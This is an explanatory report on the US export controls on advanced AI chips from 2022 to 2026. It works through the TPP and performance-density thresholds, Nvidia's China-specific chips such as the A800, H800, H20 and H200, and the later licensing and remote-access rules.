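# The October 2023 and December 2024 updates to US controls on AI chips

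## The October 2022 rule and the chips Nvidia built to fit under it

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Biden administration later tightened these export controls several times, with major updates in October 2023 and December 2024. The 2023 update changed the definition of a restricted chip and extended the rules to more countries. The 2024 update restricted high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors) and more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 entries to a trade blacklist. The 2023 update was largely a response to the American chip designer Nvidia, which was selling a new chip in China that fell just inside the limits within a month of the 2022 rule.

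### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled goods, defined by their technical characteristics, and specifies which destinations require a license. A license is permission for a particular sale, and the exporter applies for it by telling BIS what it wants to ship and to whom.

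BIS also announces in advance how it will treat license applications. It presumes approval for some goods and decides case by case for others. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, which in practice is close to a ban. The October rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), applied this presumption to most license applications for advanced chips bound for China. BIS expected the new chip controls to bring in about 1,600 more applications a year.

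Unlike controls of this kind, which apply to particular products, the Entity List applies to particular buyers. Exporters need a license to send specified goods to the organizations it names. These are organizations that BIS and other departments have reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, adds organizations by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

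Neither tool would have achieved much if it covered only exports from the United States, because Nvidia designs its AI chips there but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to a foreign-made good if the good is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. In October 2022 BIS wrote two new versions of the rule, one for advanced chips that the seller knows are going to China and one for goods going to Chinese supercomputers. BIS also widened an older version to cover more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and several national supercomputing centers.

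### What officials said they wanted

The rule's stated purpose was military. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to run surveillance "without regard for basic human rights". It also argued that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries made it hard for a seller to tell where a product would end up, which is an argument for controlling chips by what they can do, whoever the buyer is.

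Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader goal three weeks earlier. In his *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), given at a technology summit on September 16, he said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He considered that approach out of date and wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine as proof that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as prevent harm.

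In April 2023, at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, Sullivan used the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. The two speeches are compatible, but there is a tension between them. Advanced logic and memory chips go into many commercial products, so trying to keep the largest possible lead in them gives the government a reason to control more technologies.

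Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the controls to the public. When BIS revised them in October 2023, she said the changes would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions", according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary, handled more technical matters. At a November 2023 briefing cited by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), she explained how to measure a chip's area for the revised test.

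The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the 2022 rule into force within days or weeks and took public comments afterwards. Some companies objected to the lack of notice. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the following year's update, that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### Why the links between chips matter

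Training a large AI model takes far more computing than one chip can supply. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 318 years on a single chip. The model also would not fit on one chip. At one byte each, its 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would fill more than eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training also has to store other working data.

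Developers therefore divide the work among hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI training. The GPUs have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and each is idle while it waits for data. Inside a server, Nvidia's GPUs communicate over a connection called NVLink. Nvidia (2020) advertised the version in its A100 chip as almost ten times as fast as the standard connection that computers use for add-in cards. Data travels between servers over a separate, slower network.

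### The two-part test

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two conditions at once. The first concerned processing power. BIS took the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplied it by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in the numbers it works on. The threshold was 4,800. BIS later named this measure total processing performance (TPP):

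TPP = the highest value, over all bit lengths, of (trillions of operations per second × bit length)

Multiplying by bit length puts chips on a common scale, since a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The calculation gives

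312 × 16 = 4,992 and 624 × 8 = 4,992

so the A100's TPP is 4,992, just 4 percent over the line. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which apply when a chip can skip over zeros in the data. The rule disregards those.

The second condition was that a chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and all connections but not traffic to the chip's own memory. The A100's NVLink connections alone carry 600. Both thresholds were thus right at the level of the A100, which the US government had already restricted in late August.

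BIS did not spell out why it used a double test, but one reason for a second condition is that it exempts some fast chips, such as those in gaming cards, that are not built to work in large groups. The weakness of the test is that a chip that meets only one condition can be exported to China, however far it exceeds that threshold.

### The A800 and the H800

On November 7, 2022, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering the A800 to Chinese customers. It had lowered the A100's communication speed and left the processing power unchanged. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found specifications on a Chinese distributor's website that listed the A800's chip-to-chip transfer rate as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. An analyst who reviewed the specifications for Lee called the chip "a repackaged A100". The BIS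 rule covered any chip that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia told Lee that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The company had warned that the controls might affect about $400 million of sales in a single quarter.

In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer and much faster H100. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were soon using the Chinese version, the H800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers. The slower 64-bit arithmetic hurts scientific simulation, which needs that precision, but hardly matters for AI training, which mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

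The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, based on figures in the same paper. The engineers measured 432 trillion operations per second in training, which they give as 43.73 percent of the chip's 16-bit maximum. That puts the maximum at about 988 trillion and the TPP at about 15,800.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink speed (gigabytes per second) | License needed for China under the 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
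| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

It is a little absurd that the A100 needed a license while a chip with three times its processing power did not. But Nvidia had broken no rule by building to a published specification.

### How much the slower links cost

Experts quoted in Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023) expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 percent longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks. The Japan Times (2023), which carried the same story, adds that the H800 could double some costs.

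DeepSeek's account of V3 is the most detailed evidence from a user. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight, and the main run took less than two months. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that most of it consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them. This saves computing but requires a lot of communication between chips, because the experts sit on different ones. DeepSeek found that its GPUs needed about as much time for communicating as for computing, so if they had done one after the other, they would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

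To deal with this, the engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that works on two batches of data at once, so that a chip computes on one while it sends and receives data for the other. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. Finally, they wrote their own low-level communication code, which used as many as 20 of each GPU's processing cores, leaving fewer for training.

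Zhao and colleagues say they avoided a common technique called tensor parallelism in training because the reduced NVLink made it inefficient. Tensor parallelism splits a single calculation across several chips, which then have to combine their partial results at every layer of the model. To manage without it, the team had to use less memory, for instance by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

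The export rule explains only part of this work. Much of the work was aimed at traffic between servers, where each GPU's network connection carried 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. The H800's NVLink carried about 160, even after the cut. Nvidia hadn't changed the slower network connection, so an H100 cluster with the same network would have had the same bottleneck. DeepSeek even had spare NVLink capacity. It calculated that it could have sent each token to 13 experts, instead of the eight V3 uses, with the same communication overhead.

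Nobody has published a matching run on H100s, so the penalty is unknown, but the earlier estimates give a rough idea of its size. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. If the H800 made the run 10 to 30 percent longer, it added between $0.5 million and $1.3 million at that rent, plus the engineers' time. That is a minor burden for a company able to train such a model.

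The number of chips may have been the tighter limit. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. They do not say which constraints, but US rules had blocked new H800 sales to China for about a year by the time V3 appeared.

Well before DeepSeek published anything about V3, BIS had concluded that chips built to fit under the 2022 limits, such as the A800 and H800, could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET reports. In October 2023 it replaced the communication threshold with performance density, a measure of processing power per unit of chip area.

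## The October 2023 rules: new chip thresholds and more countries

On October 17, 2023, BIS released three rules. One redefined which chips need a license and extended the requirement to more countries. Another tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, and the third added 13 Chinese organizations to the Entity List. The Entity List additions took effect immediately, and most of the other changes took effect on November 17.

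### From communication speed to density

Dropping the communication threshold was enough by itself to catch the A800 and the H800, because both had a TPP above 4,800. (In one reply to a commenter, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer rate. This seems to be a mistake, since the new control contains no such limit.)

But buyers can get around a limit on each chip's TPP by using more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop customers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together match a restricted one. The controls already added up the performance of chips on the same circuit board, as CSET points out, so the remaining concern was chips on separate boards.

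The obvious remedy was a lower TPP limit. CSET thinks officials wanted to go down to 1,600, but that limit alone would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued datacenter chips, which the government had no wish to control. BIS therefore combined it with a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic dies, in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area. These transistors are three-dimensional, and manufacturers typically use them at 16 nanometers and below. Kendler said at her November briefing that the area includes the cache, the small memory built into a logic die, but not separate memory stacks. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's density by packaging it with extra memory or cheap silicon from an older process.

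Suppose a datacenter chip has a TPP of 4,800 and 800 square millimeters of logic. Its density is

4,800 ÷ 800 = 6

Now cut the design in half. The TPP falls to 2,400 and the area to 400 square millimeters, so the density is

2,400 ÷ 400 = 6

The half-size chip is far below the old limit, but its density is unchanged because its TPP and area shrank together. Under the new rule, a datacenter chip needs a full license if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92, so the half-size chip still needs one. A chip a third the size of the original, with a TPP of 1,600, also needs one, but a quarter-size chip, with a TPP of 1,200, does not. A buyer who wants the original chip's computing power would then have to connect four quarter-size chips.

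Density is also a rough guide to how modern a chip is. Newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more computing power into the same area and usually use less energy per calculation, which makes training cheaper.

BIS also clarified how to calculate TPP. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation". The new text counts a multiplication followed by an addition (D = A × B + C) as two operations, which is the convention on manufacturers' datasheets. TPP is the total for all the processing units on the chip, calculated at the highest speed the manufacturer advertises.

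### The tiers for datacenter chips

The rule has two levels of control. Chips at the stricter level require a license. For less powerful chips at the lower level, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which lets a seller ship to China after notifying BIS and waiting for its answer. The thresholds for chips designed or marketed for datacenters are as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for a sale to China |
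|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full license |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full license |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | NAC notice |
| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | NAC notice |
| Any other combination | | None under the chip thresholds |

Other rules, such as the Entity List, can still require a license for a chip in the last row.

Under these thresholds, a datacenter chip with a TPP just under 2,400 still needs neither a license nor a notice if its density is below 3.2, which requires about 750 square millimeters of logic. From 2,400 upward, the density has to be below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters, more than manufacturers can print as a single die. The most powerful unrestricted chip on one die is therefore a very large one that performs well below what its area would allow. The new test also did not limit such a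 chip's memory or its links to other chips.

BIS was still considering limits on the links between chips. It asked the public for designs that would make a chip useful in small groups but useless for training the largest models. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips that could communicate freely with each other, but whose data exchange with anything outside would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Cryptographic keys in tamperproof hardware could enforce the limit. BIS suggested it might exempt such products from the controls. By comparison, the A800 had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, and nothing prevented a customer from connecting thousands of these chips.

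### Gaming chips and the notice procedure

The rules are much lighter for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for datacenters. Those with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from the chip controls, whatever their density. Those at 4,800 or above qualify for License Exception NAC. BIS wanted to leave most consumer products alone while monitoring shipments of the fastest gaming chips, which buyers might use for other purposes.

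This makes the seller's intentions part of the test. CSET expects officials and lawyers to look for features that only a datacenter needs, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and to check how the company advertises the chip in its press releases and datasheets. A chip's links to other chips therefore still count as evidence of what it is for. BIS seems to have known that the boundary was vague, because it asked for comments on how to define it more precisely.

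A seller using NAC for a sale to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country must have a written purchase order, unless the items are commercial samples, and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a license. NAC never covers sales to military users. CSET calls NAC an expedited license and notes that nobody outside the government knew what standard the agencies would apply. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year.

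The new test treats three of Nvidia's chips like this:

| Chip | TPP | For datacenters? | Requirement for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | Yes | Full license |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Yes | Full license |
| RTX 4090 | 4,800 or more | No | NAC notice |

The A800 and H800 exceed the TPP limit, so their density makes no difference. CSET lists the RTX 4090 as eligible for NAC, which for a gaming chip means that its TPP is at least 4,800. If Nvidia had marketed the same chip for datacenters, exporting it would have required a full license.

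### More countries, and a rule that follows the company

The 2022 chip controls applied to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. The October update extended them to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS was responding to reports that Chinese companies were obtaining restricted chips through third countries, and it was particularly concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI. CSET found that, among the 43 countries, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam are where Chinese researchers most often have co-authors on AI papers.

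Of the 43 countries, 21 are under a US arms embargo, like China, and BIS reviews license applications for them with a presumption of denial. It lists the other 22 because of concerns about national security or missile technology, and reviews applications for them with a presumption of approval. Even when BIS grants a license, it learns from the application who is buying the chips and where they are going.

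BIS presumes denial, rather than approval, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. CSET gives the example of two companies that want Nvidia's H100 in Saudi Arabia. BIS would probably refuse a license for a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba and approve one for a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

The headquarters rule also applies in countries where anyone else could buy the chips without a license. A seller that knows an H100 is going to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany must apply for a license, although CSET expects BIS to decide such cases individually. According to CSET, this was the first time BIS had used a buyer's headquarters in this way to prevent evasion. The rule makes sense because a Chinese company can train a model in a German data center and transfer it to China over the internet.

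Chips that qualify for NAC get easier terms here too, because the notice requirement covers only shipments to the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. In CSET's examples, a subsidiary of Baidu in Vietnam or of ByteDance in the United Kingdom could buy an RTX 4090 without a license. The same would apply to a datacenter chip in the NAC tiers, so a Chinese company with a data center abroad could still buy a fairly capable chip without advance notice to BIS.

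### Why renting remained legal

Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips they were not allowed to buy. The new rules applied to the export, reexport or transfer of a chip, and a cloud customer never receives the chip. An American company could therefore install H100s in its own data center and sell computing time on them to a Chinese customer. The headquarters rule did not prevent this, because the company buying the chips was American.

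A commenter had warned BIS that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. It asked cloud providers how they would recognize a customer developing a large AI model with dangerous capabilities, and whether they could comply with rules requiring them to verify their customers' identities.

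This was a large gap, given what BIS wanted to achieve. If the danger lies in the models that Chinese developers train, it matters little who owns the chips. Renting has one advantage for the US government, because a provider can cut off a customer, whereas nobody can recall a chip already in China. But the 2023 rules gave providers no new duty to find out what their customers were doing.

### Foundries, equipment and the Entity List

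Restricting finished chips from Nvidia would achieve less if Chinese companies could design equivalents and have them made abroad. Foundries, companies such as TSMC that manufacture other firms' designs, do much of the world's advanced chip production. The 2022 rule already required a license for a Chinese company to send a foundry the design of a restricted chip created with US software. The update extended this requirement to companies based in any country under an arms embargo.

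However, CSET explains that foundries cannot screen a design file for TPP and density, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. BIS gave them a simpler warning sign, or "red flag": a product for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country that will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A red flag does not prove that the chip is restricted, but the foundry has to look into it before going ahead.

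A foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter by the area of the die. The estimate may be much too high, but if it is below 50 billion, the foundry doesn't need a more precise count. For close cases, BIS recommends standard design-checking software. A foundry that knows a product will combine several dies must add up the transistors on all the dies it makes for that product, but not those on dies made by others.

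The 13 additions to the Entity List were two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries and affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Entity List Additions* (2023) that it listed them because they develop advanced computing chips, which can support AI for weapons and surveillance. It cited no particular military customer or contract. BIS required a license, with a presumption of denial, to send them any goods subject to US export rules, including foreign-made goods produced with US technology. A foundry abroad would thus need a license to send the two companies chips they had designed.

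The Bureau of Industry and Security's equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added more types of chipmaking machine to the control list and extended the license requirement, which had covered China and Macau, to the 21 other arms-embargoed countries. It also gave equipment makers in the United States and friendly countries until the end of 2025 to find suppliers outside the embargoed countries or obtain licenses.

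Some of the changes came from technical comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter pointed out that a control on machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating missed a chemical method that could do the same job, so BIS added that method. Another objected that a control on tungsten deposition covered a type of machine that chipmakers had been using for more than two decades to make much older chips, so BIS described the restricted machines more specifically.

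### The official reasons

BIS defended the update mainly on military grounds, as it had the original rule, but it put more weight on large AI models. It argued that the most advanced models could improve the design and use of both conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. The possible uses it listed included unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, cyberattacks and guidance for hypersonic weapons.

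Raimondo said that the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications", according to the press release for the three rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). She also promised to minimize any unintended effect on trade. The bureau cited surveillance as another reason for the controls, saying that advanced AI can support facial recognition systems used in human rights abuses.

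The remaining reason was evasion. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers outside China. These reports are a good argument for the headquarters rule but a weaker one for controlling chips at a third of the original TPP limit. That control rests on BIS's judgment that large numbers of these chips could train the models it was worried about.

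### Objections and replies

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of politicizing trade and technology. BIS had already rejected a similar charge from a commenter, who thought the 2022 rule contradicted US support for free trade and might provoke retaliation. BIS answered that the controls were for national security, not trade protection.

Most of the detailed criticism came in the 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, which BIS answered in the texts of the 2023 rules. One commenter doubted the military argument for the controls, saying that China's weapons mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this might be true of some systems, but maintained that advanced chips were critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design them.

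Many commenters objected that the United States was acting alone. Congress had stated a preference for controls agreed with other countries, and no ally had imposed similar restrictions on its citizens' work for Chinese chipmakers. They argued that if foreign companies could sell equipment that American companies could not, China would still get it and the American companies would lose the business. Foreign manufacturers might also "design out" American parts and technology to escape the US rules, which would reduce the reach of future controls as well.

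The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that the threat was too urgent to wait for agreement. It said it expected the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with military uses, to adopt the controls too. That was unlikely, since the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member. BIS had a better answer to the concern that buyers would design out American products, saying that it would consider how easily a buyer could replace a product when it reviewed license applications, and that it had given companies in allied countries more time to adapt.

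Commenters also commonly complained that the 2022 rule was too complex. One wrote that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that smaller companies would either break it without knowing or turn down legitimate sales to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, but said it had simplified the chip calculation and replaced a vague catch-all provision with a list of nine product categories.

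Although the calculation became clearer, the rules as a whole did not become simpler, because a seller now had to consider a chip's performance density, how it was marketed, which country it was going to and where the buyer's parent company was headquartered. BIS was unsure how easily sellers could find out where the parent company was headquartered, and asked for comments on this. It argued that focused controls are bound to be more complex than a ban on trade with a whole country. That is a fair point, although the controls were now considerably broader than they had been a year earlier.

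BIS also received a comment that the 2022 rule had significantly boosted China's own suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS accepted that restrictions could create openings for Chinese companies. It said it had aimed the 2022 controls at key goods that China needed and could not make itself, and it asked the public for specific information on what Chinese companies could now produce.

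## Nvidia's H20 and what became of it, 2023 to 2026

On the day BIS released the October 2023 rules, Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand was strong worldwide. A week later it disclosed that the US government had brought forward the rules' start date for its main datacenter chips, including the A800 and H800. In November the company said that China and the other affected countries had been bringing in 20 to 25 percent of its datacenter revenue. It expected sales there to fall significantly, but growth elsewhere to more than make up for the decline. It also said it was working on products that would not need a license.

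### Three chips that needed no license

The new products were the H20, the L20 and the L2. Nvidia makes the H20, the most powerful of them for AI, from the same die as the H100, but switches off many of the processing units. Its specifications give 296 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Switching off part of a die does not make it smaller, so the whole 814 square millimeters still count toward the density:

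2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 is therefore far below the thresholds for a full license. It also does not require an NAC notice, but its TPP is little more than 1 percent below the 2,400 limit.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Why it needed neither a license nor a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 |
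| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP under 1,600 |

Nvidia kept the H20's die large and disabled most of its computing power, because splitting a restricted chip into smaller ones would have failed the density test. Complying this way is expensive, since Nvidia pays TSMC for a full H100 die and sells about 15 percent of its performance. But a chip with that much silicon can still be very good at things the test does not measure.

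### What the thresholds did not measure

The H20 is strong in the two areas that the thresholds did not cover, memory and links to other chips. It has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes and about 3,350. Its NVLink connections are as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as those of the banned H800.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory. Suppose each chip holds 70 gigabytes of weights and serves a single user. The maximum speed is the bandwidth divided by the size of the weights:

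H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

So the H20 is about 19 percent faster, with roughly a seventh of the computing power. The calculation assumes the model uses all its weights for every token, and it leaves out delays such as communication between chips.

Computing power hardly matters in this case. At one byte per weight, 70 gigabytes holds 70 billion weights. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. The H20 could do that more than 2,100 times a second if its memory could supply the weights fast enough.

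However, companies usually serve many users at once, and a chip can read the weights once for a whole batch of them. On the same assumptions, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. With large batches, the H100 can therefore be almost seven times as fast. It is also much faster at processing long prompts, because a chip processes many of a prompt's tokens together. The H20 works best when a company wants quick answers for a modest number of users per chip.

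The 2023 test worked much better for training, which depends mostly on computing power. Matching the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would take about 13,700 H20s, even if the larger cluster ran just as efficiently. But some training also involves generating a lot of text. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, the model writes many answers to each problem and is rewarded for the good ones. Generating those answers is a large part of the work, and it suits the H20 better.

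### Raimondo's warning and the H20's sales

On December 2, 2023, Raimondo seemed to rule out this kind of chip. She told a defense forum in California that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" so that China could use it for AI, she would control it "the very next day". *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reports that she singled out Nvidia, which had already responded to the October rules with three new designs. She also complained that BIS had a budget of only $200 million, about the cost of "a few fighter jets".

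Nine days later, however, she said American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China as long as they held back their best ones, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The two remarks are compatible if she thought the H20 was too weak to worry about. But Nvidia had plainly designed it around a cut line, and the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without restricting it. Even the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory exempted memory already packaged with a processor. Sales continued until April 2025, 16 months after the warning.

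Nvidia does not publish unit sales. In mid-2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to ship more than a million H20s that year at $12,000 to $13,000 each, for over $12 billion. That is plausible, since Nvidia reported $17.1 billion of revenue from all products in China in the year to January 2025. It sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, or about 370,000 chips at the same prices. A reasonable estimate for the whole period is therefore 1.4 million chips and $17 billion, though the 2024 part relies on a forecast.

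Together, those chips had the computing power of about 210,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.7 million. How much the H20 weakened the controls depends a lot on whether Chinese companies' uses for it relied more on computing power or on memory bandwidth.

### The ban and the reversal of 2025

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and a few days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, the two features the 2023 thresholds had left out.

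Nvidia had a large stock of H20s, which it had made for a single market. It first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, and eventually took a charge of $4.5 billion. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

The ban lasted three months. Becher recounts that in July, after heavy lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration assured the company that it could resume sales. In August the government said it would take 15 percent of the revenue. This was an odd condition for a national security control, because the payment did not make the chips any less useful to a Chinese supercomputer.

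By then the Chinese government had turned against the H20. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials urged companies not to buy it. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. It sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July 2025 and about $50 million worth in the next, compared with $4.6 billion before the ban.

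### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20.

BIS kept the thresholds but changed how it reviews applications. Under a rule published in January 2026, it decides case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) quotes a bureau spokesperson who said applicants must meet "significant additional national security-related requirements" to qualify. One requirement caps a chip's shipments to China at half of what the company sells in the United States.

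The government also replaced the 15 percent share with a 25 percent tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States, pay the tariff and then export them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips had to pass through the United States first.

BIS moved quickly and by May 11, 2026, had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell. The total covers the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Huamani and Rugaber list 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce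 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Hardly any of these chips arrived at first. On July 14 Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026) and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". He also pointed out that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

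The main obstacle was now the Chinese government, which was limiting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. It let in some H200s over the summer, and several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. But around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

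That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of the chip family that includes the H200 for the quarter to October 25. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, the average price would have been at most $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

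On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips and had left them out of its forecast. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US approvals were still in effect. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

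### The limits on remote access

Bessent was speaking just after the government had restricted chip rental, which the 2023 rules had left legal. The immediate background was Huang's resignation the week before, amid allegations of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

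The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide more than 12 million units of total TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Like the 2023 headquarters rule, it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that operators must add up the computing power of data centers that work together as one. Otherwise they could stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

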